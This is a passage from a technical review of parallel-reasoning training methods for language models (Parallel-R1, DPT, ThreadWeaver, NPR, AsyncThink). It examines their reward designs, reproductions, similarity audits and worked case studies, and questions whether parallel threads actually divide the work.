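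PaperNotes' unsigned summary of *Parallel-R1* reports figures from the conference version that suggest the paths are distinct. Paths in the same block had an average BLEU score (a measure of shared word sequences, from 0 to 1) of 0.0627 and an average similarity in meaning of 0.6083. Low BLEU rules out verbatim copying, but two paths can use different words for the same method. The two paths in the late trace would also score low on shared wording, and neither checks the answer. The near-duplicate threads that Qian and colleagues reported came from their own reproduction of this model.

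### Forced forking as a temporary stage

Zheng and colleagues also tried using parallel blocks as a temporary scaffold during training. They trained the Unseen variant for 200 steps with the alternating reward, which kept the parallel ratio high, and then rewarded accuracy alone. After the switch, the model forked less and less, while its accuracy on AIME25 continued to rise and peaked at 25.6%.

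The paper reports this as a 42.9% relative improvement over the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 17.9% and a gain of roughly 7.7 points. The serial model in the main results scored 14.8% on AIME25. The higher baseline may be the best point on that model's training curve, though the paper does not show the calculation. With 30 problems and 16 samples of each, 7.7 points amount to about 37 of 480 answers. Picking the highest point on a curve also favors lucky checkpoints, so the comparison is fair only if the serial model was trained for as many steps and its checkpoint was chosen the same way.

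Zheng and colleagues infer that forced forking led the model to a better region of possible policies, from which accuracy training could continue. If so, forced forking mostly improved the model's serial reasoning, and the best model gained little from dividing work among threads when it answered. Xie and Lian ask whether parallelism improves accuracy at inference or mainly serves as a training scaffold.

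The experiment does not establish that using different paths caused the improvement. The bonus rewarded any block, so 200 steps with duplicate paths, or with a bonus for some unrelated format, might have worked as well. Training one model under each of these conditions would test the explanation. In October 2025 the team released the code and the 200-step checkpoint, which makes the second stage easy to repeat, but no independent replication appears to have been published.

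### A reproduction with a much smaller gain

The main comparison has had an independent test. In October 2026 Qian and colleagues retrained Parallel-R1 on the same base model and the same hard problems, as a baseline for a method of their own. Their averages include scores for the best of 16 attempts, so they are not comparable with the original ones. Averaging only the four accuracy scores that Zheng and colleagues used gives these figures:

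| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Serial GRPO | 45.1% | 44.6% |
| Parallel-R1, Seen | 48.9% | 44.8% |
| Parallel-R1, Unseen | 47.1% (accuracy only), 46.8% (alternating) | 45.4% |

The serial model scored within about half a point of the original, but Seen lost almost all of its lead. Unseen now did better than Seen, which weakens the original suggestion that isolating the paths can harm training. Qian and colleagues stood to benefit from a baseline they could beat, and they used batches of 256 where Zheng and colleagues used 512, so the smaller gain may be partly due to their settings. Even so, an advantage that shrinks this much under a similar training setup is weak evidence that the threads contribute anything.

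With 16 attempts per problem, Parallel-R1 solved 38.5% of AIME25 problems at least once, and the serial model solved 33.3%. At 64 attempts they were about level, at 47.9% and 48.3%, and at 256 the serial model led by 56.0% to 50.9%. If training with parallel blocks had widened the range of solutions the model could find, its lead should have lasted as attempts increased. But the gap at 256 attempts is only about one and a half problems, and the test used the ordinary Parallel-R1 model, not one trained with the scaffold.

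## Diverse Parallel Thinking: an audit that found near-duplicate paths

The two paths in a Parallel-R1 block often do nearly the same work. In October 2026, Qian and colleagues had a language model compare the paths in 1,156 blocks, and it gave about 62% of the pairs a similarity score of 0.9 or more. They attribute this overlap to the outcome reward, but that explanation is less certain than the finding, because a reward for right answers can also favor threads that differ. Their remedy, Diverse Parallel Thinking (DPT), adds a small bonus to the reward when paths open with different words. It changed the wording of the paths a great deal but changed accuracy only slightly.

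### One judge, one checkpoint

Qian and colleagues took the blocks from their own 4-billion-parameter reproduction of *Parallel-R1*, after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, as it solved problems from AIME24, AIME25, AMC23 and MATH. Each block had exactly two complete paths. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the similarity of the two paths in solution approach, reasoning structure, mathematical technique, style of expression and overall strategy. It scored 61.81% of the pairs at 0.9 or higher. In one pair printed in the paper, both paths argue that the alignment of the vertices fixes the probability at 1/8, and only the phrasing differs.

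The paper does not explain how five comparisons become one score. The team checked whether the judge's written explanations were reasonable, but it reports no rate of agreement between GPT-5-mini and people who scored the pairs independently. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for other judges. Two people labeled each of 80 pairs of correct solutions and agreed on 80% of them. GPT-5.2, a larger judge, matched the settled labels on 85% of the pairs and disagreed on only two of the 64 where both people had agreed. So a model can do about as well as people at deciding whether two solutions use the same approach, but GPT-5-mini is a different model with a different scoring task, and its accuracy remains unknown.

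The audit also covers only one checkpoint. Qian and colleagues call the result "mode collapse", which implies that the paths used to differ more, but they report no score for the model before reinforcement learning. The paths may have been near-duplicates since the cold start, which used examples from grade-school problems that often have one obvious method.

Pooling the four benchmarks is another limitation, because easy problems may supply a large share of the pairs. The reproduced model forked in 94.6% of its answers on MATH, the easiest set, and in 52.1% on AIME24. On an easy step, there is often only one natural thing to write. A breakdown by benchmark would show whether the paths are just as similar on hard problems, where a second approach could matter more.

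### Why training might make paths alike

Qian and colleagues start from the fact that all the paths come from the same policy, meaning the same probability distribution over texts. For a problem x, suppose that one pattern of reasoning, τ\*, is the most likely to reach the right answer. They call this pattern the "safe mode". Training strengthens whatever most reliably leads to a right answer, so they expect the probability of every path τ_k to concentrate on it:

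$$\pi_\theta(\tau_k\mid x)\to\mathbb{1}[\tau_k=\tau^*]\quad\text{for every }k$$

The right side is 1 for the safe mode and 0 for every other pattern, so all the paths would be copies of one another.

Something like this does happen across separate rollouts. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain it without assuming that any method is better than another. An outcome reward is the same for every right answer, so it gives no reason to keep several methods or to drop any. But a method that the model already uses more often appears in more rollouts, and training reinforces it more often. For two correct methods y₁ and y₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio after one update is

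$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A^{+}K\,\bigl(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\bigr)$$

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a right answer and K is the number of rollouts. With 16 rollouts and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the first method appears about eight times and the second about five, so the gap widens. A method with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of such groups and can fade away. In a toy experiment with three right answers, training settled on one of them even when all three began equally likely.

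The effect is common in practice. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where a program can identify which of several valid solutions a model gave. Reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model reduced the variety of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, gave eight correct answers to each of 128 graph-coloring problems, but those eight contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) offers a proof that nearly all the probability for a question ends up on one strategy, under certain conditions on the learning rate and trace length. The paper defines a strategy as a group of traces whose probabilities rise and fall together during training.

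All of these results concern traces that earn their rewards separately. Threads in a block share one reward, and this changes the incentive.

### A shared reward can favor difference

Suppose each of two threads is right 60% of the time, and the parent always picks a right answer if it receives one. If the threads always give the same answer, the rollout succeeds 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the rollout fails only when both threads fail, so it succeeds 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. The average outcome reward is therefore higher when the threads fail on different occasions.

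Other researchers have used this effect deliberately by rewarding a set of ordinary rollouts based on its best member. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that such a reward preserves the diversity of a model's outputs. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that it improves exploration.

In a parallel block, the benefit depends on the parent. Let p be the probability that a thread is right, and let s be the probability that the parent picks the right answer when exactly one thread has it. With independent errors, the gain over a single thread is

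$$p^2+2p(1-p)s-p=p(1-p)(2s-1)$$

A parent that guesses has s = 0.5 and gains nothing from a second thread. A perfect parent gains 24 points when p is 0.6 but less than 5 when p is 0.95. Threads therefore get little reward for differing on problems that the model nearly always solves, and the drift that Lochab and colleagues describe may determine what the threads do there.

However, threads don't need different methods to make independent errors. Suppose method A works 60% of the time and method B 40%, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. At least one of two threads succeeds 84% of the time if both use A, but only 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76% of the time if one uses A and the other B, so the outcome reward favors using A twice. A judge would probably call the two A threads near-duplicates, but the second still helps as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

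The safe-mode argument does not hold in general because it accounts for how often each path is right on its own but not for how the errors of different paths overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about how much it claims. Its introduction says that outcome rewards inherently drive paths toward identical trajectories, but an appendix says that the discussion motivates the new reward "without establishing architecture-invariant behavior or inevitable collapse".

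### Threads that cannot tell which is which

Even when difference pays, isolated threads may have no way to arrange it. Suppose a model knows two strategies, each of which solves a different half of the problems, and it can't tell in advance which one a problem needs. If both threads choose the same strategy, they solve 50% of the problems. If each chooses at random, at least one of them picks the right strategy 75% of the time. If they always split, they solve everything. (When the model can tell which strategy a problem needs, both threads should use it, and the duplicate costs tokens but not accuracy.)

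Two threads with the same weights and the same context must choose with the same probabilities. If each picks the first strategy with probability q, the pair succeeds with probability ½ + q(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0 or 1 and highest when q is ½. So in this example the outcome reward pushes the threads toward choosing at random, which is the opposite of the collapse that Qian and colleagues predict, but it cannot raise the pair's success rate above 75%.

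Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe the same problem with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one, so if each taxi chooses by tossing a coin, they earn 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing only its own strategy.

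The same is true of the threads. If one leans 60–40 toward the first strategy while the other still chooses evenly, success stays at 75%. If the other leans 60–40 toward the second strategy at the same time, success rises to 76%. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games, when a locally best shared strategy involves chance, the players can improve on it by changing together in different ways. Training can find such a change only if the model can treat the threads differently.

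Splitting a problem into parts is harder still, because every part needs a thread. If two identical threads each pick one of two parts at random, they cover both parts half the time. Three threads cover three parts 22% of the time, and four cover four parts 9% of the time. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which forcing agents to share one policy becomes exponentially worse as the number of agents grows. The threads could avoid this problem by each doing every part, but then they would not be dividing the work.

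To do better than chance, the threads need something to distinguish them. In Parallel-R1, that could be the first path's text (Seen) or possibly position numbers (Unseen). *ParaThinker* (2025) begins each path with its own trainable marker, so the paths have different contexts from the start. A fork message can assign each thread a strategy directly, as can an outline, which *OPE* uses as its remedy. Similarly, for separate rollouts, Huang and colleagues have another model suggest a different method to each group.

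### A bonus for different first words

DPT assigns nothing to the paths. It adds two terms to the reward for a right answer:

$$R=r_c+\lambda_f r_f+\lambda_d r_d,\qquad r_d=\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\operatorname{prefix}(\tau_i,n)\neq\operatorname{prefix}(\tau_j,n)\bigr]$$

Here r_c is 1 for a right answer, r_f is 1 if the rollout contains a correctly formatted block, and r_d is the share of path pairs whose first n tokens differ. The main version uses two paths (K = 2) and compares only their first tokens (n = 1), with λ_f = 0.2 and λ_d = 0.1. A rollout with a right answer and a correctly formatted block therefore gets a reward of 1.2 if both paths start with the same token and 1.3 if they don't. As in Parallel-R1's alternating schedule, this full reward applies only in the last two of every ten training steps.

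Because the reward is a sum of terms, a response with a wrong answer still gets 0.3 if it contains a block whose paths begin differently. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the advantages depend only on the format and on how the paths begin.

The idea behind the bonus is that a different first word changes the probabilities of everything that follows. But paths with different openings can use the same strategy, since "First" and "Initially" can introduce the same derivation, and paths with the same opening can diverge later. Qian and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and describe the bonus as a proxy that takes little compute.

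The coordination problem also applies to the bonus. If two isolated paths have the same context, the model can't learn to start one with "Algebraically" and the other with "Geometrically". It can only make its choice of first word more random. With ten equally likely opening words, for example, two independent paths would differ and earn the bonus 90% of the time, whether or not those words led to different methods.

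### Much more varied wording, slightly better answers

To measure the effect on wording, Qian and colleagues use *Jaccard distance*. For two paths with sets of distinct tokens A and B, it is

$$d_J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A distance of 0 means the paths use exactly the same tokens, and 1 means they share none. The table shows results for the Unseen variant, with accuracy for single answers.

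| Benchmark | Accuracy, Parallel-R1 | Accuracy, DPT | Jaccard distance, Parallel-R1 | Jaccard distance, DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 18.3% | 18.5% | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| AIME24 | 16.5% | 18.1% | 0.581 | 0.923 |
| AMC23 | 63.6% | 64.4% | 0.529 | 0.911 |
| MATH | 83.2% | 84.5% | 0.567 | 0.886 |

Paths in the reproduced Parallel-R1 shared 42–47% of their combined vocabulary, while those in DPT shared 7–11%. Average accuracy on single answers rose only from 45.4% to 46.4%. AIME25 had the largest change in wording and the smallest gain in accuracy.

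The paper's headline average, which also counts success within 16 attempts on the AIME and AMC sets, rose from 49.3% to 51.3%. Nearly half of the increase comes from AIME24 with 16 attempts, where the score rose from 37.1% to 43.3%. Another table lists 40.2% for the same setting, which would lower DPT's average to 50.8%. The AIME25 score in the same row is also 40.2%, so the AIME24 figure there may be a copying error.

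Qian and colleagues tested seven versions of the bonus, with prefixes of one to four tokens. The averages ranged from 49.5% to 51.3%, with no steady trend as the prefix grew. All seven scored above the model without a bonus, which averaged 49.3%. This suggests that the bonus helps a little, but the comparison relies on one score for that model, and the team chose its main version because it had the highest average on these same benchmarks. Rewarding the Jaccard distance between whole paths lowered the average to 47.8%.

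More varied wording is weak evidence of more varied work. Jaccard distance depends partly on length. If one path uses 10 distinct tokens and the other 100, the distance is at least 0.9 whatever they contain. Lee and colleagues also examined DIVER, a training method with a version that rewards differences in wording among separate rollouts, and found that 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity came from pairs of solutions with the same approach. On a 3-billion-parameter model, 16 correct solutions covered 1.52 approaches on average after this training, compared with 1.79 after ordinary GRPO. GPT-5-mini rated DPT's paths as more diverse than Parallel-R1's on all five dimensions. These ratings are better evidence than word overlap, but they come from the same unvalidated judge.

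Adding more paths should help if they explore different approaches. When DPT used four paths instead of two, its single-answer accuracy fell by 1.0 point on AIME25, 0.6 on AIME24 and 2.5 on AMC23. Success within 16 attempts rose by 1.0 point on AIME25 and 0.5 on AMC23, but fell by 5.1 on AIME24, or by 2.0 if the lower of the two published figures is correct. Qian and colleagues conclude that extra paths strengthen exploration, but the results are equally consistent with extra paths that repeat the others or that the parent cannot use.

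Parallel-R1 had scored below the serial model on AIME25 at 256 attempts, and the bonus appears to close that gap. DPT solved 57.0% of the problems at least once, but it led the serial model by less than one problem out of 30.

### An "algebraic" path and a "geometric" path

Qian and colleagues illustrate DPT with the problem of finding how many complex numbers z satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. If z has distance r from zero and angle θ, then z⁵ has distance r⁵ and angle 5θ, while z̄ has distance r and angle −θ. The equation therefore requires r⁵ = r, so r is 0 or 1. If r is 0, then z = 0. If r is 1, the angles 5θ and −θ must agree up to full turns, so 6θ is a whole number of turns. This gives six more solutions, for a total of seven.

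In the DPT trace, the parent derives r⁵ = r and then opens a block. One path factors the equation as r(r⁴ − 1) = 0 and concludes that r is 0 or 1. The other offers a "geometric interpretation", in which r is either 0 or on the unit circle, because r⁴ = 1 only when r = 1. (In fact z lies on the unit circle, since r is a distance.) Both paths solve the same small equation and return the same two values, though Qian and colleagues present them as algebraic and geometric viewpoints. Neither deals with the angles. After the join, the parent works out 6θ, finds the six solutions and adds z = 0.

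Removing either path would leave the parent with the same information, so these are redundant samples with different labels. The paths open with different words and would earn the full bonus. They share only about 12 of their 40 distinct words and expressions, giving a Jaccard distance of roughly 0.7, above the Parallel-R1 average on every benchmark. Different wording and labels therefore don't show whether the threads did different work.

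Parallel-R1 gets the same problem wrong, but its error comes before the block. The parent counts −θ twice and writes 7θ instead of 6θ, which gives seven angles and a total of eight solutions. Both paths then repeat the 7θ, and the summary reports that they confirm the answer. Substituting a seventh of a turn for θ would have exposed the mistake, because z⁵ then has an angle of five sevenths of a turn and z̄ an angle of six sevenths.

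The two traces don't show that DPT's paths are better at correcting errors, because DPT's parent had made no error before the block. In Parallel-R1, a path that used a different method could have caught the parent's error. Multiplying both sides of the original equation by z gives z⁶ = r², which becomes z⁶ = 1 when r is 1. That equation has six solutions, so the path would have returned a total of seven, contradicting the parent's eight.

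## ThreadWeaver and Native Parallel Reasoner: running in parallel is not dividing the work

The paths in Parallel-R1 start without assigned tasks. ThreadWeaver and Native Parallel Reasoner (NPR), both released in December 2025, give each thread a number and a short written task before it starts, so the threads no longer have identical contexts when they choose what to do. Both run their threads at the same time and report speed as a main result, but neither measures how much the threads' work overlaps, and both papers include traces in which threads repeat each other.

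### The Multiverse design

Both systems build on Multiverse, which Yang and colleagues released in June 2025. A Multiverse model opens a block by writing a goal and a numbered outline with one entry per thread. Each thread starts with its number and can attend to the whole outline, but not to the other threads. When all the threads have ended, the model writes a conclusion with their full text in its context.

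Yang and colleagues taught this format by supervised training alone, on 1,000 serial traces that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 53.8% of AIME24 problems, while a serial model trained on the same data solved 54.6%. The parallel model did little of its reasoning in parallel, writing only 1.18 times as many tokens in total as on its critical path.

One rewritten trace appears to split a problem into parts. The problem asks how many fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, have a numerator and denominator whose product is 20!, the product of the integers from 1 to 20. Each thread takes one prime and computes how many times it divides 20!, such as 18 times for 2 and 8 times for 3. The threads don't overlap, but the problem can be solved without these exponents. The numerator and denominator share no factors, so all the factors of a given prime go to one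 or the other. Eight primes allow 2⁸ = 256 assignments, and half of them give a fraction below 1, so the answer is 128.

### How GPT-5 made the examples for ThreadWeaver

For ThreadWeaver, Lian and colleagues rewrote serial traces from Qwen3-8B, the model they planned to train. They kept most of the original wording, so the model mainly had to learn where to fork. Qwen3-8B reached 74.5% on AIME24 after training on these examples, compared with 62.2% after training on the Multiverse examples, which came from another model's traces.

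GPT-5 first listed the steps of each line-numbered trace and marked neighboring steps that did not depend on one another. A program then put those steps into separate threads. Next, GPT-5 removed phrases such as "as before" when they referred to another thread, and wrote an outline entry for each thread. An entry could name a method but not its result. After filtering, 959 of 1,000 traces remained.

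The instructions to GPT-5 called for each case to be a separate step, described different checks as often independent, and ruled out "significantly imbalanced parallel blocks". So if the finished model assigns cases to separate threads of similar length, it may have learned this from the examples rather than from the reward.

GPT-5 also wrote each outline entry to match a thread that was already finished. When the trained model solves a problem, it writes the entry first, and the thread may not follow it.

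Lian and colleagues then ran the model on about 53,000 problems and trained it on 17,491 of its own traces that had correct answers and valid structure. Those traces averaged 11,176 tokens, of which about 7,600 were in parallel blocks with roughly 2.5 threads each. Threads of equal length would have shortened the critical path by about 4,500 tokens, but the actual threads shortened it by about 2,000. The threads were therefore quite uneven before reinforcement learning, despite the instruction to GPT-5.

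### Rollouts as a tree

A ThreadWeaver rollout consists of several requests to the model, many of which begin with the same text. For training, Lian and colleagues merge them into a *trie*, a tree in which texts share a path until they first differ.

Suppose three threads of 300 tokens each follow 1,000 tokens of shared text. Three separate training examples would each include the shared text, but the trie stores it once, with three branches. The training program lays the branches end to end in one sequence and lets each token attend only to the text that leads to it in the tree. Each thread therefore has the same context in training as it had when the model wrote it. The threads' text appears again as context when the parent resumes, but it counts toward the training loss only once.

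This arrangement made a fairly small difference. With parallel rollouts, the model scored 79.9% on AIME24 and had a critical path of 16,900 tokens. When Lian and colleagues used serial rollouts for reinforcement learning instead, it scored 78.4% and had a critical path of 17,300 tokens. This suggests that the model had learned most of its forking during supervised training.

### What the speed bonus rewards

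The reward for a trace τ combines correctness with a bonus for parallelism:

$$r(\tau)=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,\bigl(1+\min(\rho\,\eta,\ \rho_{\text{clip}})\bigr),\qquad \eta=1-\frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

Here L_longest is the length of the critical path and L_total is the number of tokens in the whole trace. Lian and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 and ρ_clip to 0.2. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and between 1.0 and 1.2 for a correct one. The bonus reaches its maximum when L_longest is at most 60% of L_total.

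The formula contains nothing about what the threads do. Suppose a problem requires checking 80 numbers at 10 tokens each, and the parent writes another 200 tokens outside the block. Suppose also that multiples of 8 behave differently from other numbers, so a mathematician would treat them as a separate case. Leaving out the outline text, the possible arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Thread lengths | Total tokens | Critical path | Bonus |
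|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fork | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Multiples of 8, and all other numbers | 100 and 700 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.05 |
| Any 40 numbers, and the other 40 | 400 and 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.20 |
| All 80 numbers in both threads | 800 and 800 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

If all the answers are right, the meaningful split gets a reward of 1.05 and the even split gets 1.20. In a group with four rollouts of each kind, the mean reward is 1.125, so training makes the even split more likely and the meaningful one less likely. The reward is the same whether the 40 numbers are the first half, the odd ones or a list with no pattern.

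The meaningful split can still match the even split's average reward if it produces more right answers. Both average 0.84 when the meaningful split is 80% accurate and the even split is 70% accurate.

The last row shows redundant sampling. It earns the full bonus even though the answer arrives no sooner than it would without a fork, because η compares the critical path with the total length of the model's output, not with the length of a serial solution. Adding text to a shorter thread therefore raises η.

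Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the model inflated its bonus with redundant threads. They credit the cold start, a limit of 40,000 tokens per trace and the small size of the bonus. But a similar pattern appears in their ablation of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As with Parallel-R1's bonus for blocks, this division magnifies small differences in reward when every answer is right. With the division, total length on AIME24 averaged 30,100 tokens instead of 21,100, and the critical path averaged 18,700 instead of 16,900. These averages imply an η of about 0.38 instead of 0.20, close to the 0.40 that earns the maximum bonus, even though the critical path was longer. Accuracy was also lower, at 74.8% instead of 79.9%. The paper doesn't describe the extra text, so it's unclear whether it was redundant. Lian and colleagues dropped the division and subtracted only the mean.

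Penalizing the critical path directly would remove the incentive to duplicate. Lian and colleagues discuss this option but warn that it could also penalize reasoning that needs to be long. Zhang and colleagues later added such a penalty to their system. In one pair of runs, it made the model faster by shortening the critical path from 14,900 to 13,400 tokens. The model also ran less of its text in parallel, with the ratio of total tokens to critical path falling from 1.48 to 1.34.

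Even with this penalty, the 400–400 split would beat the 100–700 one. The same preference for balance could affect AsyncThink, which has a concurrency reward, and Kimi K2.5, which uses a critical-steps measure.

### Similar accuracy and a modest speedup

Lian and colleagues compared ThreadWeaver with a serial version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems. Lengths are in thousands of tokens. The speedup is the serial length divided by ThreadWeaver's critical path, calculated for each problem and then averaged.

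| Benchmark | Accuracy, serial | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Length, serial | Critical path, ThreadWeaver | Total, ThreadWeaver | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19.4 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 1.14× |
| AIME25 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24.6 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 1.03× |
| AMC23 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 13.8 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 1.16× |
| MATH500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 1.23× |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 1.53× |
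| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 15.2 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 1.21× |

Average accuracy was 71.9%, against 72.2% for the serial model, and the average critical path fell from 15,100 to 13,200 tokens. On 50 MATH problems, running the threads on four GPUs cut the average time to 142 seconds, from 162 seconds for serial generation on one GPU.

The largest speedup, on Minerva Math, came mostly from generating fewer tokens. ThreadWeaver's critical path was 3,300 tokens shorter than the serial model's trace, and 2,200 tokens of that reduction came from a shorter total length. On the other five benchmarks, ThreadWeaver generated 2–11% more tokens than the serial model. On AIME25, running threads in parallel shortened the critical path by 3,300 tokens, but ThreadWeaver generated 2,700 more tokens than the serial model, so the net reduction was only 600.

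Lian and colleagues attribute this overhead to the outlines and to redundancy between threads that cannot read each other's output. The extra length is the closest either paper comes to measuring overlap, but it also includes outline text and the effects of any other differences between the two models, so it can't show how much work the threads repeated.

### Threads that depart from their outlines

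Lian and colleagues illustrate threads working on "disjoint subgoals" with a solution that evaluates sin(A + B) · sin(B − A), where sin A = 0.4 and sin B = 0.5. The first outline entry calls for expanding the product algebraically, and the second for computing the cosines and substituting them. The first thread switches to a different identity because the expansion is cumbersome. The second gets about 0.09 numerically.

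In the second block, one thread completes the identity and gets exactly 0.09, while the other repeats the numerical calculation. The two methods are alternatives, since either could answer the question alone, and the second numerical thread mostly repeats earlier work. The outline entry for the exact calculation also has the wrong sign and would give −0.09, but the thread uses the correct formula. Someone who read only the outlines would therefore be wrong about two of the four threads.

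Lian and colleagues also describe a failure on the question of how many trailing zeros 42! has. The answer is the number of times 5 divides 42!, which is 8 + 1 = 9. According to their analysis, one thread should have done this calculation and the other should have tested the method on smaller factorials, but both threads did both jobs. They write that this "undermines the intended division of labor". However, the condensed trace they print shows the intended division, with 42! in one thread and 10! and 25! in the other, so if their analysis is right, condensing the threads hid the overlap.

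They don't report how often threads duplicate each other or ignore their outlines.

### NPR: training on its own filtered answers

NPR learns parallel reasoning without traces from a stronger model. Its main version starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and uses 8,000 mathematics problems. The model writes a list of one-sentence plans, then a numbered step for each plan, and finally a takeaway that compares the results. Each step is a thread, and its plan is its fork message. The template calls a plan an "independent strategy", which suggests alternative methods more than parts of a problem.

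In the first of the three training stages in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, the model learns the format through reinforcement learning. A badly formatted response loses up to 2 points, while a well-formatted one scores +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model still writes its threads one after another, so a later thread can use the text of an earlier one.

In the second stage, the trained model answers each problem several times, and a filter keeps the responses that have a correct answer and valid format. The team fine-tunes the original model on these responses, with a mask that prevents threads from reading each other. The filter does not compare the threads, so a response containing three copies of one correct solution would pass.

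The third stage is parallel reinforcement learning. Software runs the threads separately and discards any rollout with invalid structure, and the others earn +1 or −1 for correctness alone. For N problems with G rollouts each, the advantage of a rollout is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{NG})}$$

The mean comes from one problem's rollouts and the standard deviation from the whole batch. The team also removed the standard clipping of large updates, because it can stop the model from learning when to use the tags that open and close threads. The reward has no bonus for speed or for differences between threads.

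NPR averaged 65.0% over eight benchmarks, only 1.3 points above the Qwen model it started from (63.7%). Serial reinforcement learning averaged 62.0%. The paper says that NPR's training examples are more diverse than the Multiverse ones, but it infers this from higher accuracy and does not compare the threads.

### No serial fallback

The paper reports that earlier baselines fell back to serial generation on more than 30% of test cases, while NPR never did. The detailed figures cover one baseline, the Multiverse model, which used parallel reasoning in 45.8% to 76.0% of solutions, depending on the benchmark. NPR used it in 100% of solutions on all eight benchmarks.

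The paper uses the term "pseudo-parallel" alongside hidden serial fallback and doesn't define it separately. In this sense, the term refers to reasoning that is supposed to be parallel but runs serially. It doesn't cover threads that run simultaneously and repeat the same work. The paper's analysis of pseudo-parallelism counts only the solutions that use parallel reasoning.

The 100% rate probably follows from the training procedure. Parallel-R1 mostly stopped forking when it was rewarded for accuracy alone, since a serial answer could earn the same reward. NPR's final stage also rewards only accuracy, but it discards responses without the required structure, so a serial answer can never earn a reward. The 100% rate is therefore not evidence that a second thread helped on every problem.

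NPR's reported speedup of up to 4.6 times on AIME25 is in tokens per second rather than time to an answer. Three threads that write the same solution can produce nearly three times as many tokens per second as one thread, but the answer arrives no sooner.

### Two cases close to redundant sampling

The paper presents its first case study as a problem divided into subproblems. The task is to find where (2 − x) / log(2 − log(x − 2)) is defined, using base-10 logarithms. The inner logarithm requires x > 2, the outer one requires x < 102, and x cannot be 12 because the denominator would be zero. Threads could divide the work by each taking one of these conditions.

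The first plan covers all three conditions and the other two restate much of it, so the threads sample redundantly instead of dividing the work. The second thread reaches the complete answer by itself, with x between 2 and 102 but not 12. The third wrongly concludes that 12 needs no separate exclusion. The parent reviews the conditions and reaches the right answer.

The second case study is described as using different methods. The task is to find angle AHB, where H is the intersection of altitudes AD and BE in triangle ABC, and the angles at A and B are 54° and 52°. The angle at C is 74°, so AHB is 180° − 74° = 106°.

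The plans describe alternatives, but the work in the threads is close to redundant sampling. The first plan uses the angle between two altitudes, and the third uses the same fact in the formula AHB = 180° − C. The second plan relies on a quadrilateral ADHE that does not exist, because A, H and D lie on one line. Its thread starts with a wrong angle, changes approach and also ends with 180° − 74°.

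The parent then opens a second block to check the result. One thread tries ADHE again, gets stuck, and accepts 106° because the other approaches do not contradict it. That check could not have caught an error shared by the first three threads.

### What the parallel rate leaves open

NPR's parallel rate shows that the threads ran at the same time. It does not show whether they did different work or whether a short description predicts what each one did.

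Neither paper reports how much its threads overlap, which Qian and colleagues measured for Parallel-R1 with a similarity audit. Zhang and colleagues made a start by having Gemini 3 Flash label each parallel block in ThreadWeaver's released training traces as subtasks or alternatives. Applying the same labels to traces the model itself generates before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the reward changed the proportion of subtasks to alternatives. The labeling would also need a third category for threads that repeat each other.

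## AsyncThink: threads given a subtask in words

A thread in AsyncThink, which Microsoft Research released in October 2025, starts with little more than its own short task, whereas every thread in ThreadWeaver and NPR also receives the whole problem. In *The Era of Agentic Organization*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained one model to act as both the *organizer* (the parent thread) and its *workers*. They tested it on a puzzle that requires four different solutions and on mathematics problems with a single answer. Reinforcement learning without any bonus for parallelism led the model to run threads in parallel on the puzzle but to work almost serially on mathematics. The written tasks in the published traces range from a clean division into cases to a first step any solver might take.

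### An organizer that keeps working

The organizer starts a worker with a Fork, which contains a number and a *sub-query* (a task in ordinary language). It collects the result with a Join that has the same number. The organizer keeps writing after a Fork, so it can work on something else or start another worker. It waits only if it reaches a worker's Join before that worker has finished. In the systems described so far, the parent instead stops at a fork until its threads have ended.

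The *pool capacity* c limits a run to one organizer and c − 1 workers at a time. Chi and colleagues used a capacity of 2 for the puzzle and 4 for mathematics.

A worker's prompt contains general instructions for the type of task, the sub-query, and a request to return a short summary with any valid expressions the worker found. The prompt does not include the original question or the organizer's reasoning, so the sub-query must include whatever numbers and facts the worker needs.

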